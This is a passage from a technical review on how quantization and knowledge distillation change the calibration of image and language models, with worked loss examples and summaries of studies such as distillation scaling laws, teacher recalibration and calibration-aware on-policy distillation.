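In most of the language model results that report both accuracy and confidence, accuracy fell and confidence barely changed, so the gap (confidence minus accuracy) rose. This raises ECE if the model was already overconfident, as with LLaMA-7B on HellaSwag, but lowers it if the model was underconfident, until the gap passes zero. Gemma-3-1B, which Abbas and colleagues tested, lost 5.7 points of accuracy on BoolQ at 4 bits while its ECE fell by 0.020. It may have been underconfident before quantization, or its confidence may have fallen more than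 its accuracy.

Bit width mainly affects the size of the change, which was close to zero for token probabilities with FP8. At 4 bits, the change was usually a few points, but it was about 15 in two small models. The number of bits is still a poor guide for comparing methods, because plain rounding to 4 bits, GPTQ and NF4 are different operations, and LLM.int8() rounds activations that NF4 leaves untouched.

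Quantization changes smaller models more, though not always for the worse. Proskurina and colleagues found that the change in output distributions generally shrank as model size grew, and in *Bits or permutations?* the 0.6-billion-parameter model deteriorated far more at 4 bits than the 1.7-billion one. But the smallest OPT and BLOOM models became better calibrated on BoolQ. One explanation is that small models have narrower margins between answers, so rounding alters more of their answers and can shift them towards one option, which helps if that option is the more common one in the test.

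Which part of a model is quantized can matter more than the number of bits. At 8 bits, quantizing CLIP's text encoder harmed calibration more than quantizing the image encoder alone. Rababah and colleagues found that in language models the query and key weights, which determine where attention goes, are more sensitive to low precision than the value and output weights, which determine what it passes on. They measured distortion and changed answers, so the effect on calibration is still untested.

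These predictors come from comparing studies that differ in several ways at once, and the models are smaller than the largest in use. The largest model here with both an original and a quantized version is Qwen3-32B, and ECE at 2 and 3 bits is available only for models under 2 billion parameters. A study could measure confidence and accuracy separately in a larger model at each precision from 8 bits to 2, using one quantization method throughout. This would show whether confidence also stays the same in the larger model as accuracy falls.

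## Does a distilled student inherit its teacher's calibration?

A distilled student has its own weights, so only the training connects its confidence to the teacher's. In studies of image classifiers, students were mostly about as confident as their teachers but often less accurate, so their calibration could be much worse. Small language models were well calibrated when they learned from a well-calibrated teacher's full next-token probabilities, and overconfident when they learned only from its top choice.

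### The distillation loss

Most methods build on a loss that Geoffrey Hinton and co-workers proposed in 2015. For an input with true label $y$, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\left(-\log q_y\right) + \lambda\,\tau^2 \sum_{k} p_k^{(\tau)} \log \frac{p_k^{(\tau)}}{q_k^{(\tau)}}$$

Here $q$ stands for the student's probabilities and $p$ for the teacher's. The superscript $(\tau)$ means that both models' logits are divided by a temperature $\tau$ before the softmax.

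The term $-\log q_y$ is the cross-entropy on the label, the usual training loss for classifiers. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the teacher to the student. The mixing weight $\lambda$ balances the two, so the student learns only from labels at $\lambda = 0$ and only from the teacher at $\lambda = 1$.

A temperature above 1 makes the teacher's smaller probabilities easier to learn from. Teacher logits of 6, 3 and 0 give probabilities of 0.950, 0.047 and 0.002, so nearly all of the signal is about the top class. At $\tau = 3$ the probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the student can learn more easily that the second class is a much better guess than the third. Higher temperatures also shrink the student's gradients by a factor of about $\tau^2$, so the loss multiplies the divergence by $\tau^2$ to compensate.

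Distillation divides both models' logits by the same temperature, so a student with the same logits as its teacher has zero divergence from it at every temperature. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1, so the distillation temperature doesn't change the confidence of a perfect copy. Temperature scaling does change confidence because it divides only one model's logits.

### Which confidence minimizes the loss?

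Suppose a teacher gives a group of two-class inputs a confidence of 0.9 but is right on 75% of them. Suppose also that the student picks the same answers as the teacher and cannot memorize individual labels. At a distillation temperature of 1, its average loss on the group is lowest when its confidence equals

$$r = \lambda \cdot 0.9 + (1-\lambda) \cdot 0.75$$

This holds because the loss for a confidence $q$ is $-r \log q - (1-r)\log(1-q)$ plus a constant, and its derivative is zero at $q = r$.

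| Training | Best confidence for the student | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher only ($\lambda = 1$) | 0.900 | 0.150 |
| 90% teacher, 10% labels | 0.885 | 0.135 |
| Half teacher, half labels | 0.825 | 0.075 |
| Recalibrated teacher, any $\lambda$ | 0.750 | 0 |

Recalibrating the teacher removes the overconfidence entirely, while mixing in labels removes only part of it. A higher temperature weakens the effect of the labels. With equal weights and $\tau = 4$, the best confidence is about 0.85.

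Labels help only if the student treats the group as a whole. If it memorizes the label of every training image, the cross-entropy is lowest at a confidence of 1, so the label term raises confidence. Image classifiers often memorize their training labels, and Guo and colleagues attributed the classifiers' overconfidence to this. The student also has to be as accurate as the teacher. If it copies the teacher's confidence of 0.9 but is right on only 65% of the inputs, compared with the teacher's 75%, its overconfidence is 0.25 instead of 0.15.

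### Why a weaker student can still be calibrated

A student that is less accurate than its teacher doesn't have to be worse calibrated. Suppose two kinds of photograph are equally common. Wolves appear in 90% of the first kind and 30% of the second, and the rest show huskies. The teacher tells the two kinds apart and gives "wolf" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, so it is calibrated, with 80% accuracy and an average confidence of 0.8.

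If a smaller student cannot distinguish the two kinds of photograph, it has to give both the same probability. At $\tau = 1$, the KL divergence is lowest when that probability is the average of the teacher's, 0.6. The student then answers "wolf" every time with 60% confidence and is right on 60% of the photographs, so it is calibrated even though it is much less accurate than the teacher.

In general, let $s$ be whatever the student can detect about an input $x$. If the teacher gives the true probability of each answer, the best student gives

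$$q(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,P(Y=y \mid x) \;\middle|\; s\,\right] = P(Y=y \mid s)$$

The right-hand side is the true frequency of answer $y$ among inputs that the student cannot tell apart, so the student's probabilities are correct for each group of such inputs.

The argument requires a teacher that gives true probabilities, which is a stronger condition than calibration. Suppose three kinds of input are equally common and an event happens in 90% of kind A, 50% of kind B and 50% of kind C. A teacher that gives 0.7 to A and B and 0.5 to C is calibrated, because the event happens in 70% of A and B combined. A student that cannot tell A from C learns 0.6 for both, but the event happens in 70% of A and C combined. It learns 0.7 for B, where the event happens 50% of the time. The student is therefore miscalibrated even though it matches a calibrated teacher as closely as it can.

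An overconfident teacher can make its student either overconfident or underconfident. If the wolf teacher gave 0.99 and 0.1 instead of 0.9 and 0.3, the student would learn 0.545 and be right 60% of the time. The student would be slightly underconfident even though the teacher was overconfident on both kinds of photograph.

The student's calibration also depends on the loss. At $\tau = 4$, a student that cannot tell the photographs apart averages the softened probabilities, so its confidence is 0.66 instead of 0.60. Reversing the KL divergence, as some methods for language models do, also keeps the student from learning the average of the teacher's probabilities.

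Even a perfectly trained student can become miscalibrated on new data. If only one photograph in ten is of the first kind, 36% of the photographs show wolves, but the student still gives "wolf" a probability of 0.6. The teacher remains calibrated because its probabilities are correct for each kind separately.

### Language models trained on full distributions or top choices

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) ran the best test of the averaging argument in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They trained students with 198 million parameters to predict the next token of English web text, using teachers of several sizes. The students learned only from the teacher ($\lambda = 1$) at a temperature of 1, on text the teacher had not been trained on. They computed ECE by comparing the probability of the most likely next token with how often that token was right. The teachers were very well calibrated,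 with ECEs of 0.4% to 0.6%.

Some students learn from the teacher's full distribution over the vocabulary, and others only from its most likely token. Suppose that after some phrase the next word is "the" 60% of the time and "a" 40% of the time, and the teacher gives exactly these probabilities. A student trained on the full distribution learns 0.6 for "the". A student trained on the top choice sees "the" as the target every time and learns a probability close to 1, even though "the" is correct only 60% of the time.

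Busbridge and colleagues compared each student's confidence with three standards: the actual next token, the teacher's top token and the teacher's own confidence.

| Student trained on | Against the actual next token | Against the teacher's top token | Against the teacher's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | Calibrated, except for small errors at very low and very high confidence | Underconfident | Matches when the student is confident; too low at low confidence with large teachers |
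| Top token only | Overconfident | Calibrated | Mostly too high; too low at low confidence with large teachers |

The student trained on the full distribution looks underconfident when scored against the teacher's top token, because matching the teacher is easier than predicting the text. In the example, it gives "the" a probability of 0.6 but matches the teacher's top choice every time. Calibration in the ordinary sense is measured only against the actual next token.

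These results fit the averaging argument well. Students matched larger teachers less closely, as measured by KL divergence, but those trained on the full distribution were still well calibrated on the actual text. Their training was close to the ideal conditions, with nearly calibrated teachers, a temperature of 1 and too much text to memorize easily.

More training widened the difference. When Busbridge and colleagues raised the number of training tokens from about 4 billion to at least 128 billion, the ECE on the actual next token fell for students trained on the full distribution and rose for students trained on the top token. They explain that the full distribution is an unbiased estimate of the data and the top token is not, so more training on top tokens brings the student closer to the wrong target.

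Storing only part of the teacher's output saves a lot of space. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, the full distribution takes 129 kilobytes per token, or roughly 260 petabytes for the whole text collection. Keeping only the 128 largest probabilities raised the students' next-token loss by 0.11. Combining those probabilities with the actual next tokens, at $\lambda = 0.7$, brought it within 0.01 of the loss with the full distribution. This loss depends on both accuracy and calibration, so it doesn't show whether calibration recovered too.

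The experiment tested next-token prediction on web text, using models that had not been trained to follow instructions. It doesn't show that a student's confidence in its answers to questions would be equally reliable.

### How closely students match their teachers

Outside such favourable conditions, a student may differ greatly from its teacher. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, measured how often teacher and student gave the same top answer on test inputs, and the average KL divergence between their predictive distributions. They trained the students without labels ($\lambda = 1$), so the students learned only from the teacher.

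Distillation worked as intended in an easy case. The teacher, a small network called LeNet-5, was trained on only 200 handwritten digits and had a test accuracy of 84% to 86%. A student with the same architecture, distilled on up to about 750,000 images, agreed with the teacher on over 99% of the test images.

For ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, agreement was far below 99%, even though the student again had the same architecture as the teacher and could in principle have copied it exactly. Adding images from a generative model raised agreement modestly. With few images, the student was more accurate than its teacher, which a perfect copy could not be, and its accuracy fell as agreement rose. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, which is more accurate than a single network, agreement and accuracy rose together, but a large gap remained.

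High agreement between a student and its teacher can mislead, because accurate models often agree even if neither learned from the other. For example, models with accuracies of 75% and 95% must agree on at least 70% of inputs. Stanton and colleagues therefore also compared each teacher with a student of another, independently trained teacher. If that student matches the teacher as well as the teacher's own student does, both agree with it only because they are accurate.

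The experiments ruled out several explanations for the poor match between student and teacher. Larger students matched only slightly better, and the match was also poor with VGG networks, on ImageNet and in classifying film reviews by sentiment. One cause was the choice of training inputs. Students distilled on the teacher's own training images were more accurate but matched the teacher less well than students distilled on fresh images. The other cause was optimization, since students did not fully match their teachers even on the inputs used for distillation.

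Stanton and colleagues note that developers often want a small model to inherit a large model's well-calibrated uncertainty, and that this requires the student to match the teacher closely. But when the teacher is overconfident, a student that differs from it can be better calibrated, as with other compressed models.

### What happens when the teacher is recalibrated?

The worked example implies that lowering an overconfident teacher's confidence should lower the student's. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) tested this on image classifiers in *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*. They divided the teacher's logits by a fixed 1.5 before distillation. They also used a distillation temperature of 4, which divides both models' logits by 4. The student therefore matches the teacher best when its own logits equal the teacher's original logits divided by 1.5.

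The paper reports ECE separately for overconfident and underconfident bins. Subtracting the underconfident part from the overconfident part gives the signed gap, and adding that gap to accuracy gives mean confidence. The table shows the results on CIFAR-100, in percent.

| Teacher → student | Teacher's logits | Teacher accuracy | Teacher mean confidence | Student accuracy | Student mean confidence | Student ECE |
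|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet32x4 → ShuffleNetV1 | Unchanged | 79.4 | 88.7 | 72.7 | 89.6 | 16.9 |
| ResNet32x4 → ShuffleNetV1 | Divided by 1.5 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 73.7 | 81.9 | 8.7 |
| WRN-40-2 → WRN-16-2 | Unchanged | 75.6 | 86.8 | 75.3 | 86.5 | 11.1 |
| WRN-40-2 → WRN-16-2 | Divided by 1.5 | 75.6 | 77.5 | 75.9 | 78.0 | 3.6 |

With unchanged teachers, both students had nearly the same mean confidence as their teachers. WRN-16-2 was also about as accurate as its teacher, so it had about the same ECE. ShuffleNetV1 was almost 7 points less accurate than its teacher, and its ECE was higher by about the same amount. Reliability diagrams in *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (Huang, 2026) show another case where distillation did not transfer a large teacher's calibration to a small student.

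The weaker student should have been less confident than its teacher under the averaging argument, but it wasn't. One likely reason is that both networks trained on the same 50,000 images, the student for 240 passes. A student can be both confident and right on images it has seen so often, so training gives no signal of how often it will be wrong on new ones. The language model students trained on far more data, with little repetition. No study here varied the amount of repetition to test this explanation.

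When Kim and colleagues scaled the teachers' logits, the students' mean confidence fell by about 8 points in both teacher-student pairs, and their accuracy rose slightly. This is good evidence that a student's confidence follows its teacher's, although it comes from only two pairs. The scaled ResNet32x4 teacher was slightly underconfident, but its student was still overconfident by 8 points.

The paper's main claim is about the student's accuracy. Across 17 teachers, the teacher's ACE explained 92% and 90% of the variation in accuracy for two student architectures, compared with 68% and 56% for the teacher's accuracy. Kim and colleagues explain this by treating an overconfident teacher's output as a mixture of calibrated probabilities and the label. If the label makes up a share $k$ of the mixture, the loss gives the calibrated probabilities a weight of $\lambda(1-k)$. With $\lambda = 0.9$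 and $k = 0.2$, that weight falls from 0.9 to 0.72, and the label gets the rest. This approximation fails on inputs that the teacher gets wrong, because its excess confidence there goes to a wrong class.

The benefit of scaling may come from less confident targets, whether or not they are better calibrated. With the standard loss, scaling the teacher improved the student's accuracy in 10 of the 11 CIFAR-100 pairs, by 0.13 to 2.17 points, and lowered it by 0.16 points in the other. In the ResNet32x4 pair shown above, the student became more accurate and better calibrated even though scaling raised the teacher's ACE from 0.081 to 0.131. Temperatures up to 3 also helped, although they made the teacher underconfident.

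In an earlier study, *Rethinking the Knowledge Distillation From the Perspective of Model Calibration*, Yang and Song (2021) fitted the temperature on held-out data instead of fixing it. For four ResNet teachers on CIFAR-10, the fitted values ranged from 1.29 to 1.47, and the teachers' ECE fell from about 0.033 to between 0.014 and 0.021. Student accuracy rose in eight of nine pairs, by at most 0.4 points. Yang and Song did not report the students' calibration.

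### Calibrated students from overconfident teachers

Developers can also change the student's training images instead of the teacher. Mixup blends two images and their labels, for example 70% of a wolf photograph and 30% of a teapot photograph. The best output for the blend is 0.7 for wolf and 0.3 for teapot, so the student learns to give less than full confidence.

In *Distilling Calibrated Student from an Uncalibrated Teacher*, Mishra, Krishna and Mishra (2023) trained the student on the blended images to match the teacher's outputs on the original images. They also tried cutout, which blanks out a square of the image, and CutMix, which pastes in a patch from another image. The results below are for a ResNet50 teacher and a MobileNetV2 student on CIFAR-100.

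| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 79.0% | 0.104 |
| Student without a teacher | 63.2% | 0.169 |
| Distilled student | 63.9% | 0.135 |
| Distilled student with cutout | 64.0% | 0.097 |
| Distilled student with mixup | 65.9% | 0.051 |
| Distilled student with CutMix | 67.3% | 0.037 |

In all six CIFAR-100 pairs, the students distilled with mixup or CutMix had a lower ECE than their teachers. Distillation alone lowered the student's ECE or left it the same on CIFAR-100, but raised it slightly in all six pairs on the ten-class sets CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10.

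For the distilled students in these comparisons, Mishra and colleagues divided the KL divergence term of the loss by the number of classes, because the usual loss gave worse calibration. This change reduces the teacher's influence. Their main comparison also lacks a student trained with mixup but no teacher, so the improvement may come from mixup alone.

Mixup can also lower confidence too far. For the MobileNetV2 student with mixup, Mishra and colleagues report an ECE of 0.051 but only 0.001 on a second measure that counts only overconfident bins, so nearly all of the remaining error was underconfidence.

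In *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026) gave the blended images to the teacher as well. They distilled four teachers into a small MobileNetV2 with about 2.6 million parameters. On CIFAR-100 the student learned only from the teacher, at a temperature of 2. The table shows the signed gap in percentage points.

| Teacher | Teacher's gap | Student's gap without mixup | Student's gap with mixup |
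|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152V2 | +6.2 | +6.0 | +4.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | +1.2 | +4.7 | +3.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Large | −0.3 | +3.5 | +1.2 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | −2.9 | −3.1 | −3.6 |

The students' gaps ranked in the same order as the teachers', with and without mixup. ConvNeXt-Tiny was the only teacher that was more than slightly underconfident, and its students were the only underconfident ones. The students of ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-Large had higher gaps than their teachers and were much less accurate.

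Mixup lowered the gap for every teacher, which improved calibration for the three overconfident students. For example, ECE fell from 0.061 to 0.050 with ResNet152V2 and from 0.040 to 0.020 with ConvNeXt-Large. The student of ConvNeXt-Tiny, the weakest teacher, was already underconfident, and its ECE rose from 0.031 to 0.036.

Raising the distillation temperature from 2 to 10 had a similar effect. The ECE of the ViT-B/16 student fell from 0.032 to 0.016, but that of the ConvNeXt-Tiny student rose from 0.036 to 0.067 as its confidence dropped further below its accuracy. Medina and colleagues' results for ConvNeXt-Tiny contradict their statements that higher temperatures lower ECE for all teachers and that mixup improves calibration at every temperature.

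On ImageNet, where the labels had a small weight, the three stronger teachers had ECEs of 0.050 to 0.080, and their students had ECEs of 0.038 to 0.046. The weakest teacher, ConvNeXt-Tiny, was 65.9% accurate and had an ECE of 0.152. Its student was more accurate, at 69.5%, but worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.194.

The paper also claims that the method reduces overconfidence tenfold compared with a student trained without a teacher, but some of the baseline ECEs cannot be right. On CIFAR-10 the baseline has an accuracy of 96.4%, a mean confidence of 98.6% and a reported ECE of 0.107. ECE cannot exceed the sum of the error rate and one minus the mean confidence, which is about 0.05 here. On ImageNet the baseline's reported ECE of 0.127 is impossibly smaller than its signed gap (mean confidence minus accuracy) of 0.159. The comparisons between students of different teachers don't depend on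 these baselines.

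## Why can distillation make language models overconfident?

The students that Busbridge and colleagues trained on full next-token distributions were well calibrated. The teachers were nearly calibrated and read the same text as the students, and the loss led each student to average its teacher's probabilities. Other distillation methods change one or more of these conditions. Some use a loss that pulls the student towards sharper predictions than the average, some give the teacher information that the student won't have when it is used, and some start from an overconfident teacher. Studies also measure confidence differently. Some use the probabilities of tokens or answer options, while others ask the model to state its confidence as a number, and a method can change one measure without changing the other.

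### On-policy distillation and reverse KL

In ordinary distillation, the student learns from text that people or the teacher wrote. After training, it continues its own text, and an early mistake can lead to situations that never came up in training. On-policy distillation avoids this mismatch by having the student write the training text. The student answers a prompt, the teacher computes its probabilities for the next token at every position in that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

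Developers also choose which way round to measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With $p$ for the teacher's probabilities and $q$ for the student's, summed over the vocabulary, the two versions are

$$\text{forward: } \sum_v p_v \log \frac{p_v}{q_v} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } \sum_v q_v \log \frac{q_v}{p_v}$$

The ordinary distillation loss uses forward KL, and the alternative is reverse KL. Both are zero when the student matches the teacher exactly, so the choice between them matters only when it can't. Forward KL is large when the student gives almost no probability to a token that is likely under the teacher, so the student spreads its probability over all the tokens the teacher might produce. Reverse KL is large when the student gives probability to a token that is nearly impossible under the teacher, so the student avoids such tokens and concentrates its probability on the rest.

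On-policy training and reverse KL are separate choices, though they often go together. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies on-policy methods that use reverse KL, while *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) writes the on-policy loss with forward KL.

### An illustration with two inputs

Suppose, for illustration, that a calibrated teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 on one input and 0.50 on another. The two inputs are equally common, and the student cannot tell them apart, so it must give both the same probability $q$.

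The $q$ that minimizes forward KL is the average of the teacher's probabilities, 0.745. "Yes" is the right answer 74.5% of the time across the two inputs, so the student is calibrated.

With reverse KL, setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives an average of log-odds instead:

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\log\frac{0.99}{0.01} + \log\frac{0.50}{0.50}\right) = \frac{4.595 + 0}{2} \approx 2.30$$

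This makes $q$ about 0.91. The student answers "yes" with 91% confidence and is right 74.5% of the time, even though its teacher was calibrated on both inputs. Reverse KL heavily penalizes a student at 0.745 because that student would give "no" a probability of 0.255 on an input where the teacher gives "no" only 0.01.

With two equally common inputs and two possible answers, reverse KL never produces a less confident student than forward KL, but with more inputs it can. If the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 on nine inputs out of ten and 0.0001 on the tenth, the student gives "yes" 0.81 under forward KL and 0.74 under reverse KL. The reverse KL result is lower because the 0.0001 greatly reduces the average log-odds. Reverse KL is therefore a reason to expect overconfidence but doesn't guarantee it. None of the experiments below trained the same student with both losses, so they don't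 show how large the effect is in practice.

### A teacher that can see the answer

Zhang and colleagues studied a different source of overconfidence. In on-policy self-distillation, the same model is both student and teacher. The student sees only the question, while the teacher also sees extra material, such as a worked solution. The aim is to make the model answer as well without the extra material as it does with it. The model stays the same size, so this isn't compression, but a large teacher with extra material could train a small student in the same way.

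They tested two such methods, SDFT (self-distillation fine-tuning) and SDPO (self-distillation policy optimization). SDFT puts a reference answer from the data set into the teacher's prompt. SDPO has the model attempt each question several times and shows the teacher an attempt that a checking program marked correct. In both, the model ends its response with a stated confidence between 0 and 1, and the loss includes the tokens of that number.

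Distillation can make a student's stated confidence too high even when its token probabilities are well calibrated. Suppose a student cannot tell apart a group of two-option questions, and option A is correct on 70% of them and B on the rest. The teacher sees the solution and gives the correct option a probability of 0.99. With forward KL, the student learns to give A a probability of 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.696, which is well calibrated. With reverse KL, it learns 0.86, which is overconfident. If the teacher also states a confidence of 0.99 every time, the student learns to state 0.99 under either loss, although it is right on only 70% of the questions.

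Zhang and colleagues make the argument formal with two success rates. Let $\mu(x)$ be the student's chance of answering question $x$ correctly, and $\mu_T(x,z)$ the chance when the model also sees the extra material $z$. They prove three propositions:

- If $z$ carries information about whether the answer will be right, no function of $x$ alone can equal $\mu_T(x,z)$. The best guess from $x$ alone, judged by squared error, is $\mu(x)$.
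- If $z$ carries information about the response, the teacher's responses are less varied on average than responses given only $x$. Zhang and colleagues infer that reverse KL then makes the student's token probabilities too sharp.
- If the material is chosen to help, the teacher's success rate exceeds the student's on average: $\mathbb{E}[\mu_T(X,Z) - \mu(X)] > 0$. A student that learns the teacher's rate as its own confidence is biased upwards.

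The bias comes from choosing helpful material. Under the assumptions of the first proposition, $\mu_T$ averages to $\mu$ over all possible $z$, so a student that learned the average would be calibrated. The third proposition assumes that the material raises the success rate, which is nearly the same as its conclusion. That assumption is reasonable for worked solutions, but an assumption about success rates doesn't by itself determine what number the student will write.

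The argument that distillation causes overconfidence requires the teacher to state high confidence whatever the student has just written. In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores the confidence tokens after reading the student's answer, so it could compare this answer with the solution and favour a low number whenever the answer was wrong. It may not do so, because the SDFT prompt that Zhang and colleagues print includes a sample response ending in "Confidence: 1.0". The student may be learning a number that the teacher copied from its prompt, rather than a confidence the teacher derived from knowing the solution.

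The second proposition also assumes that a model without the extra material behaves like the average of the model with it, which may not be true of a real language model. Zhang and colleagues did not measure the calibration of token probabilities, so the predicted sharpening remains untested.

### Stated confidence before and after distillation

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on four-option chemistry questions and on ToolAlpaca, where the model reads a software tool's documentation and has to make the right call. The table gives mean stated confidence in percent, with the signed gap to accuracy in brackets.

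| Model and task | Before training | After SDFT | After SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 89.7 (+58.7) | 97.2 (+48.1) | 93.5 (+12.9) |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 97.1 (+32.4) | 99.6 (+32.0) | 97.3 (+31.1) |
| Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | 83.1 (+49.3) | 88.2 (+43.0) | 94.9 (+31.9) |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 91.1 (+36.7) | 98.1 (+30.5) | 98.5 (+30.5) |

Confidence rose in all eight comparisons, as expected from the argument. Zhang and colleagues write that distillation also widened the gap between confidence and accuracy, but in their figures the gap shrank in all eight, because accuracy rose by more than confidence. For example, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on chemistry from 31.0% to 80.6%. The models were severely overconfident before distillation and remained so in most cases.

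Very high confidence can still be a problem if the model states similar confidence for right and wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues measured the chance that a right answer has strictly higher stated confidence than a wrong one. This resembles the AUROC, but ties count as zero, so a model that always states 1.0 scores 0. For Qwen3-8B on tool use, SDFT cut this score from 0.396 to 0.085. SDPO, however, raised the score in all four cases.

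The overconfidence also appeared without distillation. Zhang and colleagues also trained the models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards correct answers and has no teacher. The ECE after GRPO was between 0.169 and 0.353, similar to the 0.157 to 0.314 after SDPO.

They also asked 12 leading models the same chemistry questions and described a "scaling law of miscalibration", in which greater capability doesn't eliminate overconfidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro fits this pattern, with 99.7% confidence and 71.9% accuracy, but Claude Opus 4.6 had 83.8% for both and GPT-5.2 was slightly underconfident. Developers don't disclose how they train these models, so the comparison can't show that distillation caused the overconfidence.

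### Replacing the stated number

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy, CaOPD (calibration-aware on-policy distillation), which keeps the teacher's help with the answer but changes the confidence that the student learns. For each question, the current model makes eight attempts without extra material, and a checker marks them. If five are right, the target confidence is 0.625. CaOPD replaces the confidence in both the student's response and the teacher's prompt with this number, then applies the same reverse KL loss. The model makes new attempts during training, so the target keeps up with its improving ability.

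The table shows the ECE of stated confidence.

| Model and task | SDFT | SDFT with CaOPD | SDPO | SDPO with CaOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 0.486 | 0.266 | 0.157 | 0.141 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 0.321 | 0.228 | 0.298 | 0.133 |
| Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | 0.429 | 0.176 | 0.286 | 0.241 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 0.304 | 0.177 | 0.314 | 0.180 |

ECE fell in every case, and changes in accuracy ranged from −0.4 to +4.7 points, but the models were still far from calibrated. Zhang and colleagues highlight Qwen3-8B on tool use, where CaOPD moved SDFT's signed gap from +32.0 to −0.7 points. The ECE there was still 0.228, so the near-zero gap mostly reflects overconfidence on some answers cancelling underconfidence on others.

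The number of attempts matters because it limits the values the target can take. With one attempt the target is always 0 or 1, and with four or fewer the model stayed overconfident. Where no checker exists, the teacher can write an answer with the solution in view, and the share of the student's attempts that agree with that answer can replace the success rate. With SDFT on Qwen3-8B, this gave an ECE of 0.271 on chemistry and 0.240 on tool use, slightly worse than with a checker.

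CaOPD's calibration benefit carried over unevenly between tasks. When Qwen3-8B was trained on tool use and tested on chemistry, its ECE was 0.358 with CaOPD, compared with 0.599 with SDFT alone and 0.587 before any training. When it was trained on chemistry and tested on tool use, its ECE with CaOPD was 0.307, barely below the 0.329 with SDFT and the 0.324 before training. The CaOPD model still stated 95.4% confidence on tool use while getting 64.7% right, so training on chemistry evidently did not teach it to judge its own ability in general.

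### Overconfident probabilities from the teacher's output layer

A language model can be an overconfident teacher for reasons other than extra information. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, Brown and Russell (2026) studied teachers whose answer probabilities were already badly calibrated. They measured confidence as the probability of the top answer option, so their results don't cover stated confidence.

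The teacher was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the student was DeBERTa-v3-base, a text classifier with 86 million parameters. The calibration results come from AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra word problems with five answer options. Brown and Russell suspected that the teacher's internal activations held better information than its output layer, which is designed to predict the next word of any text rather than to choose among options. They trained a probe, a small two-layer network, to predict the right option from the activations of all 28 layers. They then distilled the probe's probabilities into the student in place of the teacher's. The training loss gave a weight of 0.7 to the forward KL term and the remaining 0.3 to the true labels.

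| Model | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.5% | 44.7% | +29.8 |
| Student of the teacher | 48% | 26.6% | +21.4 |
| Probe on the teacher's activations | 52% | 50.3% | +1.7 |
| Student of the probe | 35.5% | 29.4% | +6.1 |

The student trained on the teacher was much less confident than the teacher but still badly overconfident. Averaging would produce roughly this result, because a weak student blurs the teacher's distinctions between questions but keeps much of its excess confidence. The probe learned from labelled answers, so it acted much like the recalibrated teachers in the image studies, and its student inherited a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy.

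These results are weak evidence that the probe's student is useful. Guessing would give 20% accuracy, and a student trained only on the labels reached 29.3%, practically the same as the probe's student. Brown and Russell did not report the label-trained student's confidence, so the benefit may not require a probe. They measured calibration only by comparing mean confidence with accuracy, which can hide errors because overconfidence on some examples can cancel underconfidence on others.

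Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to stated confidence in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*. They trained a linear probe on Qwen3-14B's activations, taken between its reasoning and its answer, to predict whether the answer was right. They then had the model answer trivia questions, replaced each confidence it wrote with the probe's score, and trained the model's base checkpoint, an earlier version of the same model, on the edited responses. On questions from the same source, TriviaQA, ECE was 0.178 for the original model and 0.024 for the newly trained one. On three other sets of factual questions, average ECE fell from 0.542 to 0.113.

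When Xi and colleagues left the written numbers unchanged, the student was nearly as miscalibrated as the original model, so editing the numbers accounts for most of the gain. They also tried a label similar to CaOPD's, the share of correct answers among a question's samples. The student trained on this label was less calibrated than the one trained on the probe's score, but they computed the share only once, before training, instead of refreshing it. The base checkpoint has as many parameters as the original model, so neither this experiment nor CaOPD shows whether a smaller student can learn to state calibrated confidence.

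### Distilling many passes into one

Distillation can also reduce the computation needed for good calibration. Some methods improve a model's probabilities by running it many times with different prompts or slightly different weights and averaging the results. *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk, 2025) trained a student to reproduce the result of those runs in a single run. Teacher and student were both Mistral 7B, so the reduction came from fewer runs, not a smaller model. Confidence here is the probability of the predicted class in text classification.

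An average discards information. If two prompts give an answer 0.95 and 0.55, the average is 0.75, the same as if both had given 0.75. An ordinary student learns 0.75 in both cases. Evidential distillation also has the student learn how much the runs disagree. Its outputs are the parameters $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$ of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of class probabilities:

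$$\alpha_c = 1 + \log(1 + e^{z_c}), \qquad p_c = \frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0}, \qquad \alpha_0 = \sum_c \alpha_c$$

Here $z_c$ is the logit for class $c$. Training makes the probabilities from the teacher's separate runs as likely as possible under the student's Dirichlet distribution. With two classes, parameters of 3 and 1 give a mean probability of 0.75 for the first class, and so do 30 and 10. The larger total $\alpha_0$ in the second case means that the runs agreed more closely, with a standard deviation of 0.07 instead of 0.19.

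Nemani and colleagues used two teachers, one that combined several prompts and one that sampled many versions of the weights. The table shows ECE on four tasks: sentiment in Amazon and film reviews (SST2), YouTube comments, and the topics of Yahoo questions.

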